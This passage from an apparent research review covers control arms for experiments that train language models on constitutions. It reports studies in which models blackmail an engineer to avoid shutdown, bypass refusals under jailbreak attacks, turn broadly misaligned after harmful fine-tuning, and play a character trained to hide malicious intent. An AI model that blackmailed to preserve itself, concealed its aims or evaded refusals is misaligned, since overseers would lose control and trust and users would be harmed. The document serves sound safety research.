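Even a judge that reads the text has to decide how to combine its principles. A list that favors both short answers and complete ones doesn't specify which matters more in a given case. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying the same list. In one, a language model read all the principles and chose an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the majority vote decided. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing the method therefore changed 27% of the labels. If a reversal changes 35%, that is not much more than a change of method can cause, so the two arms need to use the same method.

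The original and reversed texts also need the same judge. When different models voted on single principles, they agreed on 73% of the votes, compared with 80.5% within one model. Clifford and colleagues also tried removing weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two methods of applying the principles rose to 78%. This suggests a test of whether the original and reversed texts are equally clear. If two judges agree more often under the original text than under the reversed one, the reversed principles probably need rewriting.

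### How much an answer reveals about its text

All the checks so far require someone to choose a behavior and score it. The training method SAMI provides a more general measure, which shows how much the generator's answers depend on the text in any respect. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, developed it to train models to follow principles without human labels or example answers. It works like this:

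1. A language model writes principles and an antithesis for each. In one experiment, the helpfulness principle asked for "depth and clarity" and its antithesis for "vague and ambiguous responses".
2. The experimenter combines them into constitutions. Two principles with two versions each give four constitutions.
3. For each question, the model being trained writes one answer under each of two constitutions.
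4. The experimenter calculates how probable each answer is under each constitution. This gives a grid with two rows and two columns.
5. Training raises the probability of each answer under its own constitution relative to the other entries in the grid. The process then repeats with new answers.

The grid measures mutual information, which here means how much an answer reveals about the constitution behind it. The exact value is impractical to compute, so Fränken and colleagues use a lower bound. For a question x, constitutions c₁ to cₙ and answers y₁ to yₙ, where the model wrote each answer yⱼ under cⱼ, the bound is the average over many samples of

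(1/n) Σⱼ log₂ [ P(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / ((1/n) Σₖ P(yⱼ | x, cₖ)) ]

The fraction compares an answer's probability under its own constitution with its average probability under all the constitutions. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. SAMI's training objective averages this result with a second calculation that compares different answers under the same constitution.

Suppose one text asks for short answers and another asks for long ones. The short answer is four times as likely under the first text as under the second, so its fraction is 4 / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 1.6, and log₂ 1.6 is about 0.68. The long answer is three times as likely under the second text as under the first, so its fraction is 3 / ((3 + 1) / 2) = 1.5, and log₂ 1.5 is about 0.58. The average is 0.63 bits. If the generator ignored both texts, each fraction would be 1 and the result would be 0. If each answer were impossible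 under the other text, each fraction would be 2 and the result would be 1 bit, the maximum for two texts.

This makes the number a useful early warning. It is calculated without a judge, so a judge's preferences can't distort it, and a value near zero means that the reversed text is not affecting the answers. Before training, the bound was 0.10 for summaries by the base model Mistral-7B and 0.19 for those by the base model Mixtral-8x7B. The paper doesn't give the unit, but both values are small in any case, since four constitutions allow up to 2 bits. The summaries hardly depended on which constitution the models were given, and the dependence grew with training.

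A high value is harder to interpret, because a stock phrase can produce it. In one example, a model trained with SAMI told a user that giving out an actor's email address was not "within the scope of my constitution". If answers in only one arm contain a phrase like that, it perfectly identifies which text each answer came from, even if the behavior is the same in both arms, so the experimenter still needs the blind scores. The calculation also requires the generator's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

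SAMI's main results are win rates, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged that the trained model's answer fit the constitution better. After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B won 66% of comparisons with its untrained version on requests that tested helpfulness and 77% on requests that tested harmlessness, after a correction for length. It won 54% and 57% against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version with standard instruction tuning. A larger model trained on more varied principles, such as summarizing like a pirate, won up to 68% on the principles it had trained on and 67% on new ones.

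These rates show that the training helped, but the dialogue comparisons used only the constitution that asked for helpful and harmless answers, so a model could do well in them while ignoring every antithesis. Fränken and colleagues also removed answers that began with "I'm sorry" from the dialogue training data, to keep the model from learning to be evasive. That is sensible for training, but in a reversal test the same filter could hide that the generator mostly refuses to follow one of the texts.

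Some of the antitheses are also weak reversals. For example, the opposite of relying heavily on emojis is to "use only text", which most models do anyway. The two sets of summaries would be easy to tell apart and the bound would be high, even though only the emoji principle had changed anything. Adding a batch of answers written with no constitution would show this.

### Reversing one clause in a prompt

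*Constitutional Value Potentials* is an example of a careful check at the level of the prompt. Without retraining any models, the study gave five open-weight models requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user wanted instructions for knocking down a wasp nest above the front door that night. The study paired the same request with two versions of the system prompt, one that prioritized preventing harm, even if the answer was less complete, and one that prioritized a fully useful answer, even at some risk.

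A judge then scored from 0 to 100 how well the answer preserved each value, and the difference between the scores determined which value won. The judge saw the request, the answer and definitions of the two values, but not the clause, so it couldn't favor the answer that the clause called for. The study's longer prompts, which placed the clause among up to 25 others, also told the model not to announce or quote the policy. Such an instruction helps keep telltale phrases out of the answers.

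The scores also show which requests force a choice between the two values. An outcome counted as decisive when the two values' scores differed by at least 15 points. For the three Qwen2.5 models, 81% of outcomes were decisive across the ten main pairs of values, compared with only 46% across six pairs in which both values protect someone, such as fairness and privacy.

It also helps to know which value the model favors without a clause. On a small set of requests, Qwen2.5-7B favored autonomy over privacy by about 72 points, so a clause that puts autonomy first had little left to change. It favored harmlessness over helpfulness by only 3 points, which leaves room for a clause to shift the preference in either direction.

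The study found that the direction of the clause alone predicted most outcomes for some pairs. These were honesty against wellbeing and harmlessness against privacy in all five models, and wellbeing against privacy in three. For these pairs, predictions from the clause alone scored above 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.7 for three pairs that were more typical, including harmlessness against helpfulness.

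The study's predictions were about whether an answer violated its clause, so a pair can score high even if the clause had no effect on which value won. Suppose a model protects honesty whichever value the clause puts first. It never violates the clause that favors honesty and always violates the reversed one, so the direction of the clause predicts violations perfectly, even though reversing it didn't change the model's behavior. A model that obeyed both clauses would have no violations to predict. An experimenter should therefore report how often each value won under each clause.

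### Behavior near its ceiling

The original text may seem to have no effect in this check only because the generator already behaves as the text prescribes. *MedConstBench* put its constitutions in the system prompt and scored answers from 0 to 2 on each of four ethical principles. With no constitution, the average beneficence score on clinical dilemmas was already 1.89, so it could rise by at most 0.11 points. If a reversed text changed that score and the original did not, the two texts might still influence the generator equally strongly.

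Harder questions can help the reversal reach the training signal. The constitutions made more difference on the clinical dilemmas, where principles conflict, than on a second, more general set of questions about medical ethics.

*MedConstBench* also found that one constitution had the opposite of its intended effect on one model. The constitution drew on World Health Organization guidance and stressed patient autonomy and fair access to care. It produced the highest overall score on the dilemmas for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's autonomy score from 1.52 to 1.26 and its justice score from 1.30 to 1.04. If someone had used Llama-3-8B as a generator without checking its answers, the original arm would have trained on data that looked partly reversed.

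The other two scores also fell, so the answers had probably become worse in general rather than the opposite of what the text asked for. Scoring several behaviors, including some that the text doesn't mention, lets researchers tell a general decline from a reversal. The same model with the same text showed no such drop on the general ethics questions, so the check should use the kind of questions that the training data will contain.

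The study also suggests how large a check needs to be. A panel of nine models scored each answer, and the panel's average correlated with human scores at 0.76, compared with 0.59 for a single judge. A sample of 30 dilemmas picked the same constitution as the full set of 400 about 90% of the time. Choosing the best of four texts is easier than measuring how strongly two texts shift answers in opposite directions, so 30 questions might reveal that a generator ignores the reversed text but would be too few to show that both texts have equally strong effects.

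## Ruling out the effects of fine-tuning in general

Training on thousands of generated documents can make a model refuse less often, write longer answers or pick up the generator's tone, whatever the documents recommend. The experiment needs several experimental arms, each ruling out a different explanation, to separate these changes from the effect of the constitution.

| Arm | What it trains on | What a difference from the original arm rules out | What stays open |
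|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Nothing new | The model already behaved this way | Any further training might have had the same effect |
| Ordinary-data arm | The same amount of web text or everyday chats | More training of any kind has this effect | The cause could be the generator's style or the format of the documents |
| Neutral arm | Text from the same pipeline that says nothing about the behavior | The pipeline's style and format have this effect | Any text on the subject might work, whatever it recommends |
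| Reversed arm | Text from the same pipeline with the opposite principles | Any text on the subject has this effect | Most of the difference could come from only one of the two texts |
| Removed-rule arm | The original text without one rule | The rest of the text has this effect | Another rule on the same subject might work as well |

Khursheed and colleagues used a removed-rule arm that left out the rule against harm. The other arms are more common, but few studies have more than two of them.

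### Why a reversed arm cannot replace a neutral one

Suppose the original arm is fine-tuned on a constitution that recommends admitting uncertainty, and the neutral arm on text about gardening. If the original arm admits uncertainty more often, the constitution's recommendation could be the reason. But the difference could also come from training on thousands of pages that mention uncertainty, in which case pages praising confident answers might have had the same effect. Adding a reversed arm tests this, because the original and reversed texts discuss uncertainty equally often and differ only in what they recommend.

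However, a reversed arm doesn't show how much each text contributes, and one text can have a stronger effect than the other even when the results look symmetrical. Suppose the starting model admits uncertainty in 40% of its answers, the original arm in 50% and the reversed arm in 30%. If a neutral arm's rate is 50%, the original text had no effect and the reversed text lowered the rate by 20 points. If the neutral arm's rate is 30%, the original text raised it by 20 points and the reversed text had no effect. A developer deciding whether to keep the rule would want to know which is true.

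### Comparisons with less training or ordinary training

Two of the main experiments on constitutional documents had neither a reversed arm nor a neutral one. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on a generic set of chats. They trained their baseline only on the chats. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

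The effect is large, but it comes from removing a whole stage of training. The baseline and the other model therefore differed in the information about Claude in their training data, the amount of model-written prose in that data, and the total amount of training they received. The result shows that this stage reduces blackmail, but not how much of the reduction depends on the constitution's content.

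Their dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas allows a closer comparison. Training on it reduced misaligned behavior from 22% to about 1%, but only to 19% when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote the answers with the constitution in view. The version without the rewrite is almost a neutral arm, since it has the same kind of users, dilemmas and format. By this measure, training on such conversations accounts for about 3 points of the drop and the rewrite for the other 18, which is decent evidence for a content effect. But rewriting often improves a draft anyway. Training on answers that Claude rewrote without seeing the constitution would show how much of the 18 points came from the constitution itself.

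Researchers working with Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, instead compared training on constitutional documents with training on ordinary data. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a corpus of 394 million tokens (words or parts of words) about them. For midtraining, they mixed these documents evenly with ordinary pretraining data and gave the control only the ordinary data. They tested the models right after midtraining, after training them as assistants, and after further training on school math problems. The models trained on the constitutional documents blackmailed less often than the control at all three stages, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points.

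The control mattered most at the second stage, assistant training. Blackmail rose in every model, including the control, and the constitutional models' advantage over the control stayed about the same. Without the control, the rise in the constitutional models could have looked like the effect of midtraining wearing off. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models also did better when a user pressed them over two turns and when two values conflicted, but these gains didn't persist after assistant training.

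The researchers concluded that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure, because changing the order of the values or including explicit reasoning made little difference. But neither variation changes what the documents recommend. Claude wrote the text for all four constitutional versions, which was about AI systems and their values, while the control was trained on ordinary pretraining text. Training on a neutral corpus from the same generator would show whether Claude's prose by itself accounts for some of the reduction in blackmail. Training on a reversed corpus would show whether the model blackmails less because of the constitution's values or because it has read a lot about AI and values of any sort.

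Ordinary data is a good control for testing what later training does without the documents. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations, the control learned the other five just as well as the model trained on documents about the charter. The documents helped only with the two missing clauses, and the size of the gain depended on the model. Gemma 3 27B gained 11 points on those clauses, about a third of the largest model's gain.

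The same group found that a strong enough later stage can hide the documents' effect. They repeated the experiment on another model, using examples that both the charter and the profit motive could explain. After supervised training on these examples, midtraining on the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, all the models chose profit slightly more often than not, and the charter model differed from the control by only 8 points. In this experiment, the control was midtrained on 50 million tokens and the charter model on 190 million, so the amount of midtraining could account for part of the 8-point gap.

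### A neutral text that changed the model

*Constitutional adapters* has the most thorough neutral arm of these studies. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a fictional handbook on careful work that imitated the structure and tone of Claude's constitution. The handbook has 42 sections to the constitution's 39, with titles such as "Mistakes and spoiled work". It gives advice on doing things well but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm, power or AI.

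Claude Opus 5 then put both texts through nearly the same pipeline:

1. Extract principles from each section.
2. Invent scenarios that put pressure on each principle.
3. Draft an advice conversation or a story about each scenario.
4. Rewrite the draft with the source text in view.
5. Score the result and discard weak documents.

This produced 18,281 documents with 45.1 million tokens from the constitution and 18,289 documents with 45.8 million tokens from the handbook.

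The researchers reduced the stock phrases that distinguished the two sets of stories, but they couldn't match the vocabulary. The overlap between the most common words in the two sets was 0.46, compared with 0.92 between two halves of the same set. Any neutral text will have this problem because it has to be about a different subject. Reversed principles mostly avoid it because they prescribe the opposite behavior in the same words.

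For each corpus, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The main model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about 4 billion parameters, and each adapter had about 213,000. They trained each adapter three times with different random seeds, then tried to jailbreak the model, or trick it into answering harmful requests. Neither corpus contained jailbreaks or harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that the starting model resisted and the change in percentage points with each adapter, averaged over the three seeds.

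| How the attack disguises the request | Starting model | Handbook adapter | Constitution adapter | Constitution minus handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a question about the past | 65% | +21 | +30 | +22 |
| As code to complete | 75% | −10 | +23 | +24 |
| Inside a harmless-looking task | 76% | −23 | +21 | +22 |
| With instructions to invert refusals | 44% | −40 | +53 | +55 |

In the neutral arm, training on advice about gardening, travel and repairs removed nearly all of the model's resistance to the last attack. The handbook adapter also made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, so the model seems to have become more compliant in general. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

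As a result, comparing the constitution adapter only with the starting model can underestimate or overestimate the effect of the constitution's content. On the attack that inverts refusals, the constitution adapter scored 53 points above the starting model but 93 points above the handbook adapter. Training on the handbook had lowered the score by about 40 points, a loss that the constitution's content had to offset. On questions about the past, the handbook adapter gained 21 points, so only about 10 of the constitution adapter's 30 points depended on which text it had trained on.

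The general training effect can also change with the training method. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers used the same two corpora to train adjustments to the model's internal activations instead of its weights. This time the handbook version resisted questions about the past less often than the starting model did, by 12 to 16 points. A neutral arm therefore has to use the same method as the arm it is compared with, and the experimenter can't take an estimate of the general effect from another study.

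Multi-turn attacks are a poor test of whether neutral training weakens resistance, because the starting model had little resistance to lose. It resisted one attack only 1% of the time and the other 5%. The handbook adapter raised both figures slightly, but this is not evidence that neutral training is harmless when attacks are longer.

### Subtracting one adapter from the other

The last column of the table comes from subtracting the handbook adapter's changes from the constitution adapter's. If W is a matrix of the model's original weights, and ΔC and ΔK are the changes that the constitution and handbook adapters make to it, the new weights are

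W + α(ΔC − ΔK)

where α sets the strength and is normally 1. The idea is that the two adapters share whatever the model learned from the pipeline's style and format, so subtraction removes it and leaves the constitutional content. On attacks over several turns this helped a good deal. The constitution adapter raised resistance by about 14 points on average and the combined adapter by about 30. It also made the model refuse 10 to 18 points more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

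The improvement from subtracting the handbook adapter can't come from the flipped adapter alone. The researchers tested whether the adapter had simply learned to refuse less, in which case subtracting it would make the model refuse more. They applied the adapter alone with its sign flipped, and this weakened the model's defenses and made it more compliant, much as the unflipped adapter had.

Experimenters should not treat flipping the sign of an adapter trained on the original principles as equivalent to training a model on reversed principles, even though flipping takes much less compute. Flipping the handbook adapter did not flip its effect on behavior, and there is no reason to expect a constitutional adapter to work differently. For the same reason, experimenters who want to measure the content effect should subtract the behavior of one arm from that of the other, rather than subtract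 the weights and then measure behavior, which gives a different quantity.

The arms were still not fully matched. The researchers decided when to stop training each adapter, including those trained on the handbook, by checking its predictions on held-out documents from the constitutional corpus. The constitution adapters went through their data the maximum 16 times, while all the handbook adapters stopped sooner. The researchers also kept about half of the draft advice conversations for the constitution and two thirds of those for the handbook, so the constitutional data was filtered more strictly. And because the study had no reversed arm, it doesn't show whether the model needed this particular constitution. A text about ethics with quite different priorities might have protected it as well.

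### When every character has the same effect

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it express hostile or power-seeking views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and trained a control on very similar requests answered with secure code. The control showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

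*Context Awareness*, a study posted in March 2026, tested whether character training protects a model from becoming misaligned when it is later fine-tuned on harmful advice. The researchers took 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had trained on different characters, including good, humorous, poetic, sarcastic and sycophantic ones, and fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Then they asked general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 100. They counted answers that scored 30 or less as critically misaligned.

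Without character training, 7.0% of answers were critically misaligned. The rate was lower for all 11 characters, from 4.4% for the humorous one to 6.0% for the malicious one, whose constitution describes taking "a quiet pleasure in causing harm". The malicious character's lower rate suggests that the good character's principles were not what protected the model, as a developer who had tested only that character might have concluded.

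The good and malicious characters are only approximate reversals of each other, but they are close enough to try the earlier formulas. The good character's rate was between 4.4% and 6.0%, so the content effect is at most 0.8 points and the general training effect is a reduction of 1.0 to 1.8 points. On this reading, most of the protection came from character training itself, regardless of which character was trained.

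The result for all 11 characters is weaker evidence than it sounds because the study compared each one with the same baseline. If the baseline's rate was high by chance, all 11 would look protective. The malicious character differed from the baseline by 12 answers out of 1,200. The authors also wrote a constitution that taught the model to tell different kinds of messages apart but included no moral traits. With it, the rate was 7.9%, slightly worse than the baseline, though this came from only about 240 answers.

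The test may also have missed a real difference in content. The malicious character's constitution requires it to hide its intentions, and its answers scored an average of 98.1 out of 100 before any harmful fine-tuning. A judge that couldn't detect the malice then would probably have trouble detecting it after the fine-tuning.

The protection might also be smaller in an ordinary sequence of training stages. In these experiments, each character's adapter stayed frozen during the harmful fine-tuning, which trained a new adapter on top of it. The harmful training could therefore counteract the character but not overwrite its weights, whereas in an ordinary sequence it could do both.

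Several readers commented that the study needed a neutral control. One suggested fine-tuning a model on varied neutral data for the same number of steps before the harmful training, because any extra fine-tuning might make a model harder to change afterward. The authors replied that they were working on this. They planned to train some models through the same pipeline on a neutral constitution, with traits such as "I read what the user writes before responding", and others on varied data without any constitution. If both gave the same protection as the 11 characters, the cause would be extra fine-tuning. If only the neutral constitution did, the cause would be something about the pipeline, such as the variety of situations it generates.

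Neither explanation works for Llama 3.1 8B. The good and loving characters produced no critically misaligned answers in 1,200 tries each, but the sarcastic character produced them 17.2% of the time. Its average score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for the model without character training. The pipeline was the same, so the text must have made the difference. One commenter pointed out that a sarcastic person might give blatantly bad advice, in which case the harmful examples would have fit the sarcastic character and reinforced it. But the same character had a rate of 5.3% on Qwen, so even this explanation depends on something in the starting model.

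Opposed texts have also moved models in the same direction in other experiments. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) measured how often a model follows a content moderation policy that conflicts with its usual decisions. It compared models fine-tuned on looser or stricter policies with an untuned model given the policy in its prompt. Every fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B did worse than the prompted model. For Llama, fine-tuning on the stricter policy lowered success by 26.7 points for hate speech and raised it by 35 points for medical misinformation. The looser policy had the opposite pattern, but its medical training set had only 527 of the planned 1,500 examples, and most were labeled for removal. Because those labels largely contradicted the looser policy, the medical result is weak evidence about looser policies in general.

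Comparing only with the starting model would be even more misleading in an experiment from *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026). The researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI assistants either as mostly helping others or as mostly exploiting them. The copies then played a game in which they could send part of $10 to another player, who received three times the amount and could send some back. As expected, the model that had read about exploitative users sent less than the one that had read about helpful users. But both sent more than the starting model, so someone who compared only the model that had read about exploitative users with the starting model would naturally conclude that reading about exploitation makes a model more trusting.

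On another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the two kinds of training shifted giving by similar amounts in opposite directions. The starting model sent a stranger $2.30, the helpful-user version $3.40 and the exploitative-user version $1.10. The content effect was therefore about $1.15, and the general training effect was close to zero. Kumar and colleagues also trained two reference arms, one in which users mainly pursued their own legitimate goals and one in which they simply wanted to finish a task. These arms could have helped explain why both Qwen models became more generous, but the trust-game comparison did not include them.

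### A reward model that learned politeness

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) uses a neutral arm to separate two changes in a reward model that would otherwise look like one. The researchers took a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. Each pair had a sound answer and a harmful one, with the harmful one labeled as better, the reverse of the usual labeling. In another arm, they did the same with financial advice.

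The neutral arm also used 1,000 pairs of medical answers, but both answers in each pair were sound, and the label favored the more polite one. The starting model showed no strong preference about politeness, choosing the more polite answer 40% of the time, so the model trained in this arm had a real preference to learn. This makes the neutral arm a better match for the harmful arms than training on random labels would be.

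| Model | Average lead of the sound answer, in reward points | Share of test pairs where the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.1 | 0% |
| Trained on politeness | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | −2.6 | 87.6% |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | −3.6 | 97.6% |

Training on politeness removed most of the sound answers' lead, even though it had nothing to do with harm. Only harmful training made the model prefer harmful answers. Puri and Prakash found the same pattern in the model's internal representations. Every kind of training made the representations of sound and harmful answers much more alike, reducing the angle between them from 27.6 degrees to about 4, but only harmful training changed which of the two lined up better with the direction the model uses to compute its score.

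How much of the change can be attributed to fine-tuning in general depends heavily on the measure. The lead fell by 39.7 points between the starting model and the one trained on harmful medical advice, and politeness training alone accounts for 34.1 of those points, or 86%. But training also shrank the standard deviation of the leads from 13.3 to 2.3. Measured in standard deviations, politeness training accounts for about 37% of the change. Measured by how often the model preferred the harmful answer, it accounts for 11%. If the reward model's job is to pick the better of two answers, the last figure is the relevant one. Experimenters should choose the measure before training, because afterward they could pick one that makes the general effect look large or small.

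Checking the models partway through training also showed that the general change came before the content effect. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the medical arm's scores had already shrunk sharply, but it preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs. A short pilot run could therefore show a big change in scores but no difference in direction, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the reversed labels don't work.

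The 9.5% in the neutral arm suggests that neutral data is hard to write. The polite answers also tended to be vaguer than the less polite ones. In one pair about headaches, the less polite answer mentioned caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, while the polite one offered sympathy and told the user to drink water. The harmful answers in the test were often the more reassuring ones, so a model that had learned to prefer reassurance would sometimes choose them. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter, the neutral arm's figure rose to about 19%. Another arm, trained on the original pairs of harmful and sound answers with the correct labels, would have been useful because it would show how the scores change when only the labels differ.

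### Choosing neutral text and matching the amount

Scrambled text seems like a safer choice because it contains no recommendations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared it with a short introduction placed before harmful training examples. The introduction made the bad behavior less surprising, which weakened the push toward broad misalignment in the first training step. Scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of that effect. Scrambled text works for a few words at the start of an example, but a whole corpus of it would mostly train the model to write nonsense. Neutral documents therefore have to be readable, which gives them a subject and a point of view.

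The same paper shows that controls for other interventions also have effects. Preventing training from changing a part of the model associated with misaligned characters lowered a measure of misalignment by 0.541. Protecting a random part of the same size lowered it by 0.149, over a quarter as much.

The arms also need to match in the amount of training, which is easy to overlook when they come from different projects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared harmful fine-tuning with training a model to play characters such as the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. To test whether the amount of training explained the difference, the researchers repeated the character training with the same number of examples and the same settings as the harmful runs. With 7,049 examples, a measure of whether Llama internally represented its claims as true rose by 0.17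 after character training and by 0.44 after harmful fine-tuning. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain that gap, although the two datasets still differed in nearly every other way.

Constitutions used in the same training pipeline can partly serve as controls for one another. *Side Effects of Character Training* scored each of its character-trained models on every constitution in the set. If all the models score higher on a kindness constitution, the pipeline is probably the cause, but if only the model trained on kindness does, the constitution's text is the more likely cause. The study found that most of the models learned the intended values. This comparison requires no extra training once the models exist. However, none of the constitutions is neutral, so the experimenter also has to score the starting model to measure how far the pipeline moved all the models together.

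## Ruling out dispositions from pretraining

If a starting model is already polite in 95% of its answers, a constitution that prescribes politeness can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. The reversed text could lower it much further, but only by overcoming a tendency the model formed in pretraining or earlier tuning. The two versions will probably change the model's behavior by different amounts, and the gap between the two resulting models will depend on that tendency as well as on the text.

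### How a habit distorts the content effect

Percentage points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale, because moving from 95% to 99% takes a stronger push than moving from 50% to 54%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. If p is the rate of a behavior, its log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 for a rate of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about 4.6 for 99%. In the invented results below, the original text always raises the log-odds by 1 and the reversed text always lowers them by 1.

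| Starting rate | Original arm | Reversed arm | Content effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 76.8% | 9.6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 1.2 |

The texts are equally strong in every row, but the content effect shrinks from 23 points to about 1. In the last row, with 200 answers per arm, an experimenter would find about one impolite answer in the original arm and about five in the reversed arm, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Converting the rates to log-odds recovers the push of 1 in each direction, but only if there are enough answers to measure how often the rare impolite ones occur.

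The conversion doesn't help if the habit is hard to train away. Suppose the reversed text lowers politeness only from 90% to 87%. A developer might conclude that the pipeline does little to make the model follow the text, even though the same pipeline could have shifted a newly invented preference by 40 percentage points.

A habit can also make the content effect look too large. Suppose a test offers two options, and the starting model picks the polite one 90% of the time, the original arm 92% and the reversed arm 50%. The content effect is then 21 points. But the 50% could be guessing, as with the GPT-3 models and flipped labels, so the reversed text may have damaged the model's politeness without teaching it rudeness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts a similar view of emergent misalignment from Giordani, that harmful fine-tuning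 erodes a model's existing alignment rather than teaching it new behavior. If a neutral arm also dropped to 50%, erosion would be the better explanation. If the reversed arm fell well below 50%, the model must have learned something from the reversed text.

### How firmly habits hold

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behavior when it is trained further. In one experiment, they saved three copies of a pretrained model at different points during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained the earlier copies on the later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training back toward the pretrained model gave a lower loss, meaning a better fit, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions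 also used different answers as training data, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models that had seen more of the good examples started better but deteriorated faster. After Llama2-7B was trained on 1,000 safe examples, it took 961 unsafe ones to bring its outputs back close to those of the pretrained model. After 10,000 safe examples, it took only 729.

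Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment with negative reviews first and positive ones second. The models rebounded in this order too, so elasticity isn't limited to good behavior, and a model trained on reversed principles can lose its training in the same way. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A small model trained on only 0.1 trillion tokens showed almost no resistance.

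The researchers explain this by the sizes of the datasets. Let N₁ be the amount of pretraining data and N₂ the much smaller amount of tuning data. For a small amount of further training on something else, they derive that, roughly,

change in fit to tuning data ≈ −(N₁ / N₂) × change in fit to pretraining data

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the tuning data, the model's fit to the tuning data worsens by about 10,000 times the change in its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. Their derivation assumes both datasets follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and they call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

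The rebound experiments are less decisive evidence of a pull toward pretraining than the theory suggests. Their second stage trained the models directly on the opposite behavior, so a fast decline could be ordinary learning from the new examples. The better evidence is that the decline slowed once the models were close to their pretrained behavior. In a reversal experiment, such a pull would weaken the effect of whichever principles oppose the model's pretraining habits, and later training could widen the difference between the two arms. The experimenter should therefore test both arms right after training on the principles and again after both have received the same later training.

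Some habits come from tuning itself. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during tuning. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. When they instead used Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, the same model became 15 points more supportive.

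Later preference training usually changed these positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values. Bhatia and colleagues got larger changes with pairs they built to differ in values. Their study shows that a few thousand steps of instruction tuning can create what a later experimenter would call a prior disposition. It doesn't contradict the elasticity results, because it didn't examine how pretraining forms values. Dispositions from instruction tuning may be hard to remove. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), attempts to fine-tune models away from the default assistant personality have either failed or made the models seriously unstable.

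### Adding well-behaved and badly behaved AIs to pretraining

The most direct way to test whether pretraining creates a disposition is to change the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed, and two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these last two models got documents in which AIs behaved well in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents in which they behaved badly. Both sets covered the same situations, with about 2,800 documents per situation in each set, so comparing the two models is close to a true reversal.

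Each model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, which suggests that some of the model's disposition came from ordinary web text. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate only to 51%, while documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%.

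A ceiling can't explain why the results were so lopsided, because from 45% there was more room to rise than to fall. The model may have already learned from the web what it could learn from the documents about badly behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues also point out that the documents about well-behaved AIs often described the AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, so they may have contained more information.

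Timing mattered too. The researchers trained further models that read the synthetic documents only late in training:

| When the model read the documents | Badly behaved AIs | Well-behaved AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 51% | 9% |
| Only in midtraining, the last 9% or so | 67% | 6% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 1% |

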